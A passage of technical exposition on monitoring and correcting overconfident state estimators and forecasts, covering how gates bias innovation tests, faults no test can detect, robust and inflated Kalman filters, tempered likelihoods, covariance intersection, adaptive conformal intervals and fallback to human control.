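Any monitor of this kind also has to wait for the outcomes. A Kalman filter's next measurement arrives almost immediately, but a 12-month inflation forecast takes a year to check. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, used e-processes to test several models on data from the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. Forecasts made a month apart overlap, so their errors are related, which slows the test further. One valid rule for 12-month forecasts keeps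 twelve scores, each using every twelfth month, and requires the average of their highest values to reach 135 instead of 20.

Grob and colleagues found that simple models, such as a forecast of no change with a bell-curve margin of error, were generally well calibrated, but a Bayesian vector autoregression, a type of forecasting model, tended to be overconfident. Its worst failures came in the United States during the financial crisis and in the euro area when inflation surged after the pandemic. Tests on the whole record often missed such episodes. If a model predicts too little inflation for two years and too much for the next two, the combined record can look well calibrated. These results are a reason to monitor continuously even when the overall record looks good.

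### A gate can hide the fault

If engineers average the normalised innovation squared (NIS) over only the measurements that a gate accepts, they leave out the strongest evidence of a fault.

*Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) derives the size of this effect for a correct filter. With two measured quantities, the average NIS should be 2. A gate designed to accept 99% of good measurements rejects any measurement with an NIS above 9.21, and the average of the accepted values is 1.907. If the gate accepts 95%, the average is 1.685. Someone who expects 2 would wrongly conclude that the filter is too cautious.

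The effect is much larger when the filter is wrong. Suppose the innovations in both directions have $r$ times the variance that the filter calculates. Without a gate, the NIS then follows an exponential distribution with mean $2r$. With a gate at $g$, the average of the accepted values is

$$2r-\frac{g}{e^{g/2r}-1}$$

The earlier filter assumed a hundredth of the true process noise, and the ratio of its innovation variances was 6.57/1.105, or 5.94. The table uses this ratio for both quantities, with a 99% gate.

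| Actual ÷ calculated variance | Average NIS, all measurements | Average NIS, accepted only | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1% |
| 5.94 | 11.9 | 4.0 | 46% |
| 100 | 200 | 4.6 | 95% |

The gate cuts the average from 11.9 to 4.0, so a serious fault looks like a moderate one. For a fault of this kind, the average of the accepted values can't exceed 4.6, half the gate's limit, however large the errors get. The calculation keeps the variance ratio fixed, but in a real filter, rejecting measurements also changes later predictions. If the gate rejects every reading, as Hitomi's did, there are no accepted values to average.

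The share of rejected measurements is a much better signal. If an alarm goes off whenever a filter rejects two or more of ten readings, a sound filter sets it off in 0.4% of groups of ten, and the filter in the second row sets it off in 98%.

When a gate lowers the NIS, automatic tuning can make a correct filter overconfident. In a simulation by Or, a filter tracked a moving object with a 95% gate and adjusted its assumed measurement noise to bring the average NIS to 2. The assumed noise was correct at the start, but the gate lowered the NIS, so the tuning reduced the assumed variance by 20%. This made the predicted innovations smaller and the gate stricter, so the filter rejected more good measurements. It used 91% of readings, compared with 94% when the assumed noise stayed fixed.

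Comparing the NIS with the correct value for the gate fixed most of this, and the assumed variance ended 4% too high. Even so, the average normalised estimation error squared, which should be 4 for this filter, was 4.4, compared with 5.0 under the ordinary tuning. The filter could therefore pass a corrected NIS test and still be overconfident about the object's position and speed.

Trackers that receive several candidate measurements often use the one nearest to the prediction, which makes the innovations look smaller. With two candidates inside a 95% gate, the average NIS is only 0.91, according to a calculation by Or.

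### Errors that no test of the innovations can detect

Some faults produce exactly the same measurements as a healthy system in a different state. No test that uses only those measurements and the model's predictions can detect these faults, no matter how long it runs.

A constant sensor bias is one example. Suppose the thermometer in the water tank starts to read 2 °C too high. After a few steps, the estimate from the filter with $Q=1$ and $R=4$ is also 2 °C too high. Readings from a biased thermometer in a tank at 20 °C have the same distribution as readings from a good thermometer in a tank at 22 °C, so the innovations return to normal. The 95% intervals then contain the true temperature only 64% of the time for as long as the bias lasts.

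The innovations contain evidence of the fault only while the estimate is moving to its new level. The average innovation starts at 2 °C, then falls to 1.2, 0.7 and so on toward zero. Even a test given the fault's exact start time and size could detect it only 25% of the time, at a false alarm rate of 5%. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the later innovations contain almost no evidence.

If the bias instead grows by 0.1 °C per reading, the average innovation settles at 0.26 °C, a tenth of its standard deviation. A CUSUM tuned for exactly this shift, with a false alarm every 465 readings, would take about 230 readings to detect it. By then the thermometer would read 23 °C too high. The alarm also wouldn't identify the thermometer as the cause, since a slowly warming tank would produce the same innovations.

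Errors can also lie in a direction that the sensors don't measure. Let $H$ be the matrix that turns the state into predicted measurements and $F$ the one that moves the state forward by a step. An error $d$ in the estimate has no effect on any innovation if

$$Hd=0,\quad HFd=0,\quad HF^2d=0,\;\dots$$

If a train measures only its speed, its filter has to work out the position by adding up the distance travelled. When the starting position is wrong by 500 metres, every later speed reading matches the filter's prediction just as well as if the position were right. The filter may report a standard deviation of 10 metres, and the innovations won't show that this is too small. The robot discussed earlier had the same problem with its compass heading, which its readings couldn't determine.

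Both kinds of error can occur together. If a worn wheel makes the train's speed sensor read 1% too high, the speed estimate has the same bias and the position error grows by 10 metres per kilometre. Only a different kind of measurement, such as a satellite fix or a trackside marker, can reveal the error.

Bayesian networks can have undetectable errors too. In the earlier hospital example, 10% of patients had a disease, and its symptom occurred in 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. The symptom therefore appears in 18% of patients and raises the probability of disease to 50%. Suppose the disease falls to 1% of patients, but an allergen gives the symptom to 17.3% of healthy people. The symptom still appears in 18% of patients, but the correct probability of disease for those who have it is 5%. If the network observes only this symptom, all the scores in the last section stay the same.

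Observing a second symptom could reveal the change. If the second symptom has the same frequencies as the first and is independent of it given the disease, 9% of patients have both symptoms before the change and 3.8% have both after it. Whether a system can detect an error therefore depends on what it measures as well as how it tests the measurements.

### Is there enough time to act?

An alarm prevents harm only if the detection delay plus the response time is shorter than the time from the fault to the damage. Comparing them requires converting the delay from readings into time. Twenty readings take two seconds for a sensor that reports ten times a second, but five years for quarterly economic figures.

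In the drift example, suppose damage occurs once the estimate is off by 1 unit, which takes about ten steps. A test given the start time and speed of the rise in advance would detect it by then 60% of the time at a false alarm rate of 5%, but only 12% of the time at a rate of 0.1%. Real monitors lack this information, so they must do worse. If the system can tolerate an error of 1.8 units, there are 20 steps before damage occurs, and the same ideal test detects the rise 97% of the time at the 0.1% rate. A safe design here needs either a larger tolerance or a better sensor, because ten steps of readings from this sensor contain too little evidence for any test to detect the rise reliably.

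Some faults leave plenty of time for an alarm. The Hitomi satellite turned slowly for almost six hours before its thrusters took over, so even a slow test could have given a useful warning if someone had been ready to act on it.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor whose alarm triggers an intervention chosen in advance. The monitor checks a barrier certificate, which is a function of a system's state that is at least 1 outside the safe region and never rises on average as the system runs. If the function starts at 0.05, the chance of ever leaving the safe region is at most 5%. But a function learned from data may be wrong, or may become wrong when conditions change, so the monitor uses an e-process to accumulate evidence that the function is rising on average. In a test on a robot controlled by a neural network,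 the monitor and intervention reduced the number of unsafe runs, and the calculations took an average of 0.43 milliseconds per step.

They stress that an alarm is evidence against the certificate and doesn't predict that the system is about to become unsafe, so it could come long before any danger, or too late. If the length of a task is known, their method can make the threshold easier to reach early on, which gives faster warnings but raises the limit on false alarms.

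A system that recalibrates after each alarm still has a period of poor coverage. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, study prediction intervals that discard old calibration data when a test detects drift. They prove a lower limit on the total coverage error that any method must accumulate when the data change in unknown ways. Their method comes close to this limit, but the limit applies to the total over time, and a single bad interval can cause an accident.

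## What can a system do when its stated confidence cannot be trusted?

An alarm is evidence that a model and its data disagree, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong. Suppose the water tank's thermometer reads 80 °C when the filter predicts 20 °C. The filter should ignore the reading if the thermometer has failed, but follow it if the heater has jammed. Hitomi and the lunar lander were lost after their software ignored correct readings, but software that follows every reading will also follow faulty ones.

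A single reading isn't enough to tell whether the water has changed suddenly or the reading is bad. The filter's predicted variance for the innovation is the sum of its old variance, the process noise and the measurement noise, here 3 + 1 + 4 = 8. Adding 1,000 to the process noise can represent a sudden change in the water, and adding 1,000 to the measurement noise can represent a bad reading. Either way, the predicted variance becomes 1,008, so a reading of 80 °C is equally probable under both explanations. But the new estimate is 79.8 °C under the first and 20.2 °C under the second.

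If the next reading is close to 20 °C, the first was probably a glitch, and if it is close to 80 °C, the change has lasted. But a loose wire can also cause a reading of 80 °C every time, so more readings from the same thermometer won't distinguish a lasting fault from hot water. A second thermometer can, if it doesn't share a power supply or another cause of failure with the first.

Knowledge of the physical system also helps. A large tank can't warm by 60 degrees in a second, so a fault is the better explanation for such a jump. But this knowledge can go out of date, as it did when ispace moved its landing site from a plain to a crater.

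### Discounting surprising readings

An ordinary Kalman filter assumes that measurement noise follows a bell curve, under which very large errors are practically impossible. A filter that assumes a heavy-tailed distribution allows for occasional large errors, so it gives a very surprising reading less weight.

Walsh (2024), in *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering*, builds such a filter by treating the noise variance of each reading as unknown. Two settings, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, describe which variances are likely. For a single measured quantity, the filter calculates a provisional variance from the gap between the reading $z$ and the current estimate $\hat{x}$:

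$$r=\frac{\tfrac12(z-\hat{x})^2+\beta}{\alpha+\tfrac12}$$

It then does an ordinary Kalman update with $r$ in place of $R$, recalculates $r$ from the new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. A final correction increases the calculated variance to allow for uncertainty about $r$. The table shows this method applied to the tank, with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=4$, which give an average noise variance of 4, the same as before.

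| Reading | Ordinary filter: estimate | Variance | Heavy-tailed filter: estimate | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 °C | 21.0 °C | 2.0 | 21.4 °C | 1.3 |
| 30 °C | 25.0 °C | 2.0 | 22.3 °C | 5.2 |
| 80 °C | 50.0 °C | 2.0 | 20.3 °C | 4.0 |

The predicted variance was 4 before the reading. A reading of 30 °C raises it to 5.2, because that reading could plausibly be good or bad. A reading of 80 °C is so extreme that it barely affects the filter's estimate, and the variance stays near 4.

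This is the wrong response if the water really is at 80 °C. After ten readings of 80 °C, the heavy-tailed filter's estimate is only 28 °C, with a standard deviation of 3.8 °C. It takes about 20 readings to reach 80 °C, while the ordinary filter gets within a degree in eight. Walsh's filter does not allow for sudden changes in the state itself, so it can be very overconfident after such a change.

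Walsh compared it with an ordinary Kalman filter and three robust filters on a simulated object moving at nearly constant velocity, with 1,000 runs of 600 position measurements for each of three kinds of noise. The first robust filter, the probabilistic data association filter, weighs the chance that a reading belongs to the object against the chance that it is unrelated. The second raises the assumed noise for any reading more than three predicted standard deviations from the predicted value. The third, like the filter being tested, treats the noise level as unknown, but it uses a different approximation. Walsh counted a track as lost if its squared error after the first quarter of the run exceeded the ordinary filter's worst in any run.

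| Lost tracks out of 1,000 | Bell-curve noise | 10% of readings are outliers | Heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh's filter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probabilistic data association | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| Noise raised for outliers | 0 | 3 | 28 |
| Other unknown-noise filter | 0 | 2 | 36 |

The heavy-tailed noise in the last column matched the assumptions of Walsh's filter, which gave it an advantage there. The noise in the middle column matched the assumptions of the data association filter, but Walsh's filter still lost no tracks, and its variance was about right once it had settled. The data association filter was overconfident under noise it wasn't designed for. This is decent evidence that a heavy-tailed model is the safer choice when nobody knows what the outliers will look like.

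The protection has drawbacks. With bell-curve noise, Walsh's filter had clearly larger errors than the ordinary filter and was overconfident for about the first 100 updates. It also needed several updates, usually fewer than ten, for each reading instead of one.

### Letting a gate reopen

A gate goes further than a heavy-tailed model because it gives a rejected reading no weight. *Outlier detection in state-space models using mean-shift penalisation* (Shankar, Wilms and colleagues, 2025) explains how one rejection can lead the gate to keep rejecting good readings, as Hitomi's did.

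They propose a small change. When the gate rejects a reading, the filter multiplies its variance by a number $b$:

$$P_k=b\,P^-_k$$

With $b=1$, this is the ordinary gate. They recommend $b=2$. Each rejection then doubles the variance, which widens the gate for the next reading.

If the water in the tank jumps to 80 °C and stays there, an ordinary gate set to accept 99% of good readings rejects the first 535, because the variance grows by only 1 per step. With doubling, the filter in effect treats the first seven readings as a fault, then accepts the eighth and moves its estimate to 79.6 °C.

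A thermometer stuck at 80 °C would produce the same result. The filter would accept the eighth false reading, and after a repair it would reject the next seven correct ones. Shankar and colleagues warn that large values of $b$ let the filter accept outliers sooner when several come in a row. Choosing $b$ therefore means guessing how long faults last. If glitches rarely last more than three readings, a gate that reopens after seven is reasonable.

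Outliers can also distort the records engineers use to estimate a filter's noise levels before it goes into use. Shankar and colleagues simulated records of 1,000 positions and replaced a tenth of the positions with points from a distant cluster. The usual method, maximum likelihood, estimated the measurement noise with 83 times as much error as a version supplied with a list of the outliers. A filter with such an inflated noise setting would give too little weight to real changes.

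Their own method, ROAMS, gives each time step an optional shift that can account for an unusual reading, and adds a penalty for each shift it uses. It then fits the model to the remaining readings. Its error in the same test was only 1.02 times that of the version given the answers. But when the outliers were at varying distances, it found only about 40% of the closest ones. It also always marks fewer than half of the readings as outliers, because there is little reason to call readings outliers if most of them disagree with the model.

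### Following the change

Inflation counters the shrinking gain that makes a filter slow to follow a change. It adds variance when the innovations are too large.

*Learning Cross-Coupled and Regime-Dependent Dynamics for Aerial Manipulation* (Yadav, Ujjawal and colleagues, 2026) uses it on a flying robot with an arm. A physical model predicts the robot's motion, and a neural network supplies features for predicting that model's errors. The system combines these features using weights that it updates in flight with Kalman-style equations. When the robot picks up a load, the old weights become wrong, but their variance is still small.

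The system therefore calculates a mismatch score $g$ from recent normalised squared innovations. When $g$ is above 1, it adds part of the original variance $P_0$ back:

$$P^-_k=P_{k-1}+\rho_kP_0,\qquad \rho_k=c\,(g_{k-1}-1)$$

Here $c$ is a constant, and $\rho$ has an upper limit. Suppose the variance of a weight has fallen from 1 to 0.01. If the noise variance is 1 and the feature equals 1, each new observation corrects only 1% of the error. Adding $\rho=0.2$ raises the variance to 0.21 and the correction to 17%.

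The rule for calculating $g$ is a practical way to tell a sensor fault from a real change. The score exceeds 1 only if several of the robot's measured quantities disagree with their predictions at once. A new load affects many of them, while a bad reading usually affects one. The update also gives extreme readings less weight, so the system discounts an isolated outlier but adapts when several quantities deviate together. This can still fail if several sensors share a fault, or if a real change affects only one quantity.

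Yadav and colleagues also run a second copy of the weights that never receives extra variance, and calculate the score from that copy. Otherwise, inflating the variance would increase the predicted size of the innovations and turn off the signal that triggered the inflation. They report more accurate predictions and better tracking on a real robot as its load changed. They set the thresholds from normal flights, so the score isn't a formal test with a known false alarm rate.

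Weather forecasters use a gentler version of inflation. Their ensemble filters estimate uncertainty from the spread among many simulations, which tends to be too small, so forecasters routinely widen it. Constant inflation doesn't need a detector, but it makes the estimates noisier when conditions are stable.

### Retraining after an alarm

KalmanNet, the learned filter described earlier, has no variance to inflate. Zhang and colleagues retrain it instead, with a learning rate that depends on the score $p_t$ from the network that monitors it:

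$$\eta_t=\epsilon\,\max(p_t-\text{threshold},\,0)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a constant. They also compared the retrained filter with an ordinary Kalman filter that was told when the change happened and what the new values were. The comparison covered abrupt and gradual changes in either noise level, and changes in how the object moved or how the sensor measured it. With a measurement noise variance of 1, the retrained filter's mean squared error in position was between 4 and 31 times that of the informed filter. Without retraining, KalmanNet's error was at least three times larger again. Retraining therefore recovers part of the loss, but knowing what has changed is worth much more.

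The score uses only the size of the innovations, which doesn't distinguish a sensor fault from a change in the world. Retraining always brings the predictions closer to the readings, so if a thermometer began to drift, the filter would probably learn to follow the drift. Zhang and colleagues tested single changes in fairly short records, so it is unclear how errors would build up over many rounds of retraining.

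### Giving the evidence less weight

The remedies so far are for noise and states that change. Double counting needs a different one, which speech engineers already used in a similar form. It raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' theorem:

$$\text{posterior}\;\propto\;\text{prior}\times\text{likelihood}^{\,\eta}$$

In the newspaper example, five copied stories gave odds of 243 to 1. With the power $\eta=1/5$, they give the correct odds of 3 to 1. For $n$ equally reliable thermometers whose errors have correlation $r$, the right power is $1/[1+(n-1)r]$. With ten thermometers and a correlation of 0.3, that power is 0.27, and using it raises the share of 95% intervals that contain the true temperature from 69% to 95%.

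The power $\eta$ is hard to choose when the correlation is unknown. Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, explain that one can't simply learn $\eta$ from the same data as the model's other unknowns. They set part of the data aside, fit the model to the rest with different values of $\eta$, and see which values best predict the held-out part. The result is a probability distribution over $\eta$, which shows how well the data determine it. They relate this method to SafeBayes, by Grünwald and van Ommen, which chooses the power by predicting observations in sequence.

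One example is a hidden Markov model with continuous states, in blocks of six steps. The first and last states in each block are known and the other four are hidden. The fitted model assumes the same measurement noise at every step, but in the worst case the noise's true standard deviation is 1 for known states and 0.5 for hidden ones. The readings of hidden states are therefore misleading evidence about the noise at known states, and $\eta$ sets how much weight those readings get.

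Lee and colleagues created 100 data sets, each with 10 blocks for fitting and 50 for choosing $\eta$. When the two noise levels differed, the chosen power generally gave better predictions than using the doubtful readings at full weight or leaving them out. Ordinary Bayesian inference did better when the noise levels were the same. The fault in this example is a wrong noise variance, so a reduced weight can help with faults other than double counting.

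Double counting is a more likely cause in their study of word meanings. The model used the surrounding words to sort uses of a word such as "bank" by sense, in English texts written between 1810 and 2010. It ignores word order, and its clues are as likely to overlap as those in the documents that caused problems for naive Bayes. In five data sets for "bank", the best power was about 0.25, which reduces a likelihood ratio of 10,000 to 10. The model predicted new text better with the chosen powers than with full weight. For one set, the average estimate of the power $\eta$ stayed between 0.225 and 0.325 as the share of data used to choose it rose from a fifth to four fifths.

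A large training set can make this method uninformative. Lee and colleagues cite a result by McLatchie and colleagues that predictions become insensitive to the power as the training data grow. At any reasonable power, the posterior is then so narrow that its width hardly affects the predictions, even if that width is badly wrong.

A power chosen before a shift also reflects the dependence that existed before it. While the two valve sensors failed independently, the right power was 1. After the technician connected them to one power supply, the right power was 1/2, which would have reduced the model's confidence from 99.7% to the correct 95%. Using 1/2 from the start would have prevented this overconfidence, but before the change the model would have given 95% confidence to answers that were right 99.7% of the time.

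### Combining estimates with unknown overlap

Robots, ships and sensors often exchange finished estimates instead of raw measurements, which makes it easy to count one measurement several times. Suppose robots A and B each estimate an object's position with a variance of 4, from independent measurements. A sends its estimate to B, which combines the two and correctly calculates a variance of 2. B sends the result back, and A combines it with its own estimate as if the two were independent, which gives 1.33. After four messages in total, the calculated variance is 0.5, although the true variance can't be below 2 without a new measurement.

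Covariance intersection prevents this without requiring the correlation. For two estimates $x_1$ and $x_2$ with variances $P_1$ and $P_2$, it chooses a weight $\omega$ between 0 and 1 and calculates

$$\frac1P=\frac{\omega}{P_1}+\frac{1-\omega}{P_2},\qquad x=P\Big[\frac{\omega}{P_1}x_1+\frac{1-\omega}{P_2}x_2\Big]$$

Ordinary fusion adds the two precisions ($1/P_1$ and $1/P_2$) in full, while this formula takes their weighted average. To see why it is safe, take the worst case, in which both errors move in perfect step. The standard deviation of the result is then

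$$P\Big[\frac{\omega}{\sqrt{P_1}}+\frac{1-\omega}{\sqrt{P_2}}\Big]$$

The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so the square of this expression is at most $P^2\times 1/P$, or $P$. The stated variance is therefore never too small, whatever the correlation, provided $P_1$ and $P_2$ weren't too small already. If one robot's own filter is overconfident, the combined estimate can be too.

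For a single quantity, the method gives the smallest variance when it uses the better estimate alone. The robots' variance would stay at 4, and they would lose the real improvement to 2. The method is more useful when the estimates are accurate about different things. Suppose A knows the object's east-west position to within a standard deviation of 1 metre and its north-south position to within 10, while B has these figures reversed. With equal weights, the matrix version of the formula gives a standard deviation of 1.4 metres in both directions. If their errors were independent, the actual standard deviation would be 1.0 metres, so the result would be underconfident.

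### A state for everything else

A model can't assign probability to an explanation it doesn't contain, but its builder can add a vague one. In the vibration example, the worn state had a probability of 99.99% after a reading of 10 because the only alternative was the normal state. The builder could add an "unknown" state with a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, whose readings follow a very wide bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, centred between the curves for the other two states.

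| Reading | Probability of the unknown state |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 6 | 96% |
| 10 | over 99.99% |

The wide curve assigns little probability to any particular reading, so it gives a reading more probability than the known states do only when both of them fit that reading very poorly.

The same idea works for the measles patient diagnosed by a network that contained only flu and colds. The builder can add an unknown disease that is a thousandth as common as flu and causes each symptom half the time. Given the fever, rash and white spots, the probability of the unknown disease is 93%, although the builder never entered anything about measles. For a patient with only a fever, it stays close to zero.

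But the unknown state detects only faults whose readings it fits better than the other states do. If a new fault makes the vibration readings stay near 3, the worn state fits each reading better than the unknown state does, so the worn state's probability keeps rising. Readings from a sensor stuck at 0 fit the normal state even better. Detecting a stuck sensor would require another state with a very narrow curve.

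In a Kalman filter, an unknown state can take the form of a second version of the model with much larger process noise, and a third version can have much larger measurement noise. Running all three and updating their probabilities makes the choice between following and ignoring a surprising reading part of the model. As with the reading of 80 °C, a real change and a bad measurement may be equally probable at first. The combined posterior can then have two peaks, near 20 °C and 80 °C, which describe the evidence more accurately than a narrow interval around 50 °C.

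### Intervals that adjust to recent errors

Conformal methods set the width of an interval from a model's past errors instead of its stated variance. A simple version for changing conditions adjusts the half-width $q$ after every outcome:

$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\gamma\,(m_t-\alpha)$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the target share of misses, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the adjustment. For 95% intervals with $\gamma=0.5$, a miss increases the half-width by 0.475 and a hit decreases it by 0.025. These changes balance at one miss for every 19 hits.

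This guarantees long-run coverage with almost no assumptions about the data. Adding up the changes over $T$ outcomes gives

$$q_{T+1}-q_1=\gamma\,(\text{number of misses}-\alpha T)$$

If errors never exceed $B$, the half-width can't drift far. Above $B$ there are no misses, so it shrinks, and below zero every outcome is a miss, so it grows. The total change is therefore at most $B+\gamma$, and

$$\Big|\frac{\text{number of misses}}{T}-\alpha\Big|\le\frac{B+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

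The bound holds even if the data are dependent, the world changes or the model is wrong. With $B=10$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the share of misses over 1,000 outcomes is within 2.1 percentage points of 5%.

Over the first 20 outcomes after a shift, however, the same formula allows a gap of 105 points, so it guarantees nothing. Suppose the standard deviation of a forecaster's errors suddenly rises from 1 to 3. The interval's half-width starts at about 1.96 and must reach 5.88 to restore 95% coverage. With $\gamma=0.5$, coverage falls to about 49%, then recovers to about 76% after 10 outcomes, 87% after 25 and 90% after 40. Intervals that are slightly too wide at other times can offset these misses in the long-run average, but that doesn't help someone who relied on an interval just after the change.

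A larger $\gamma$ speeds up the recovery but makes the width fluctuate more when nothing has changed. Late feedback makes $\gamma$ harder to choose. For monthly forecasts of inflation a year ahead, the first 12 forecasts after a change all have the old width. In the following year, the method still reacts to misses by those narrow intervals, even though it has already started widening new ones. With $\gamma=1$, the half-width would on average reach about 7.5 by the end of that year, well past the 5.88 required.

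Conformal prediction also requires outcomes that are eventually observed. For a Kalman filter, these are usually the next sensor readings, not the hidden state. If a tank's thermometer reads 2 °C too high, conformal intervals can contain 95% of its future readings but often miss the true temperature.

### Handing over control

Sometimes the best response is to stop relying on the model. A count of rejected readings or a test of the innovations is a better trigger for this than the model's own posterior, which stayed at 99.7% in the valve example after the sensors began to fail together.

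A system that uses a Kalman filter can fall back on the raw sensor readings, but this simpler method isn't always safer. In the earlier examples, it would have reduced the errors after the process noise rose, but made them much larger after the measurement noise rose. The choice of fallback therefore depends on whether the world or the sensor has changed.

A person can look for evidence that the model doesn't have, for example by putting another thermometer in the water. But people need time, clear instructions and alarms that are usually worth answering. If a monitor gives one false alarm a day and a real fault occurs once in three years, operators will see about 1,100 false alarms for each real one. The fallback also needs testing. The Hitomi satellite switched to a safe mode, and the wrong thruster settings in that mode destroyed it.

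The safest fallback is an action that is acceptable whether the surprising reading is correct or the sensor is faulty. When the tank's thermometer suddenly reads 80 °C, the control system can switch off the heater. If the water is hot, this stops it from getting hotter, and if the thermometer is broken, the water goes cold until someone checks. A train can often stop for the same reason, but an aircraft in flight can't, so it needs a second source of information that is still reliable when the first one fails.
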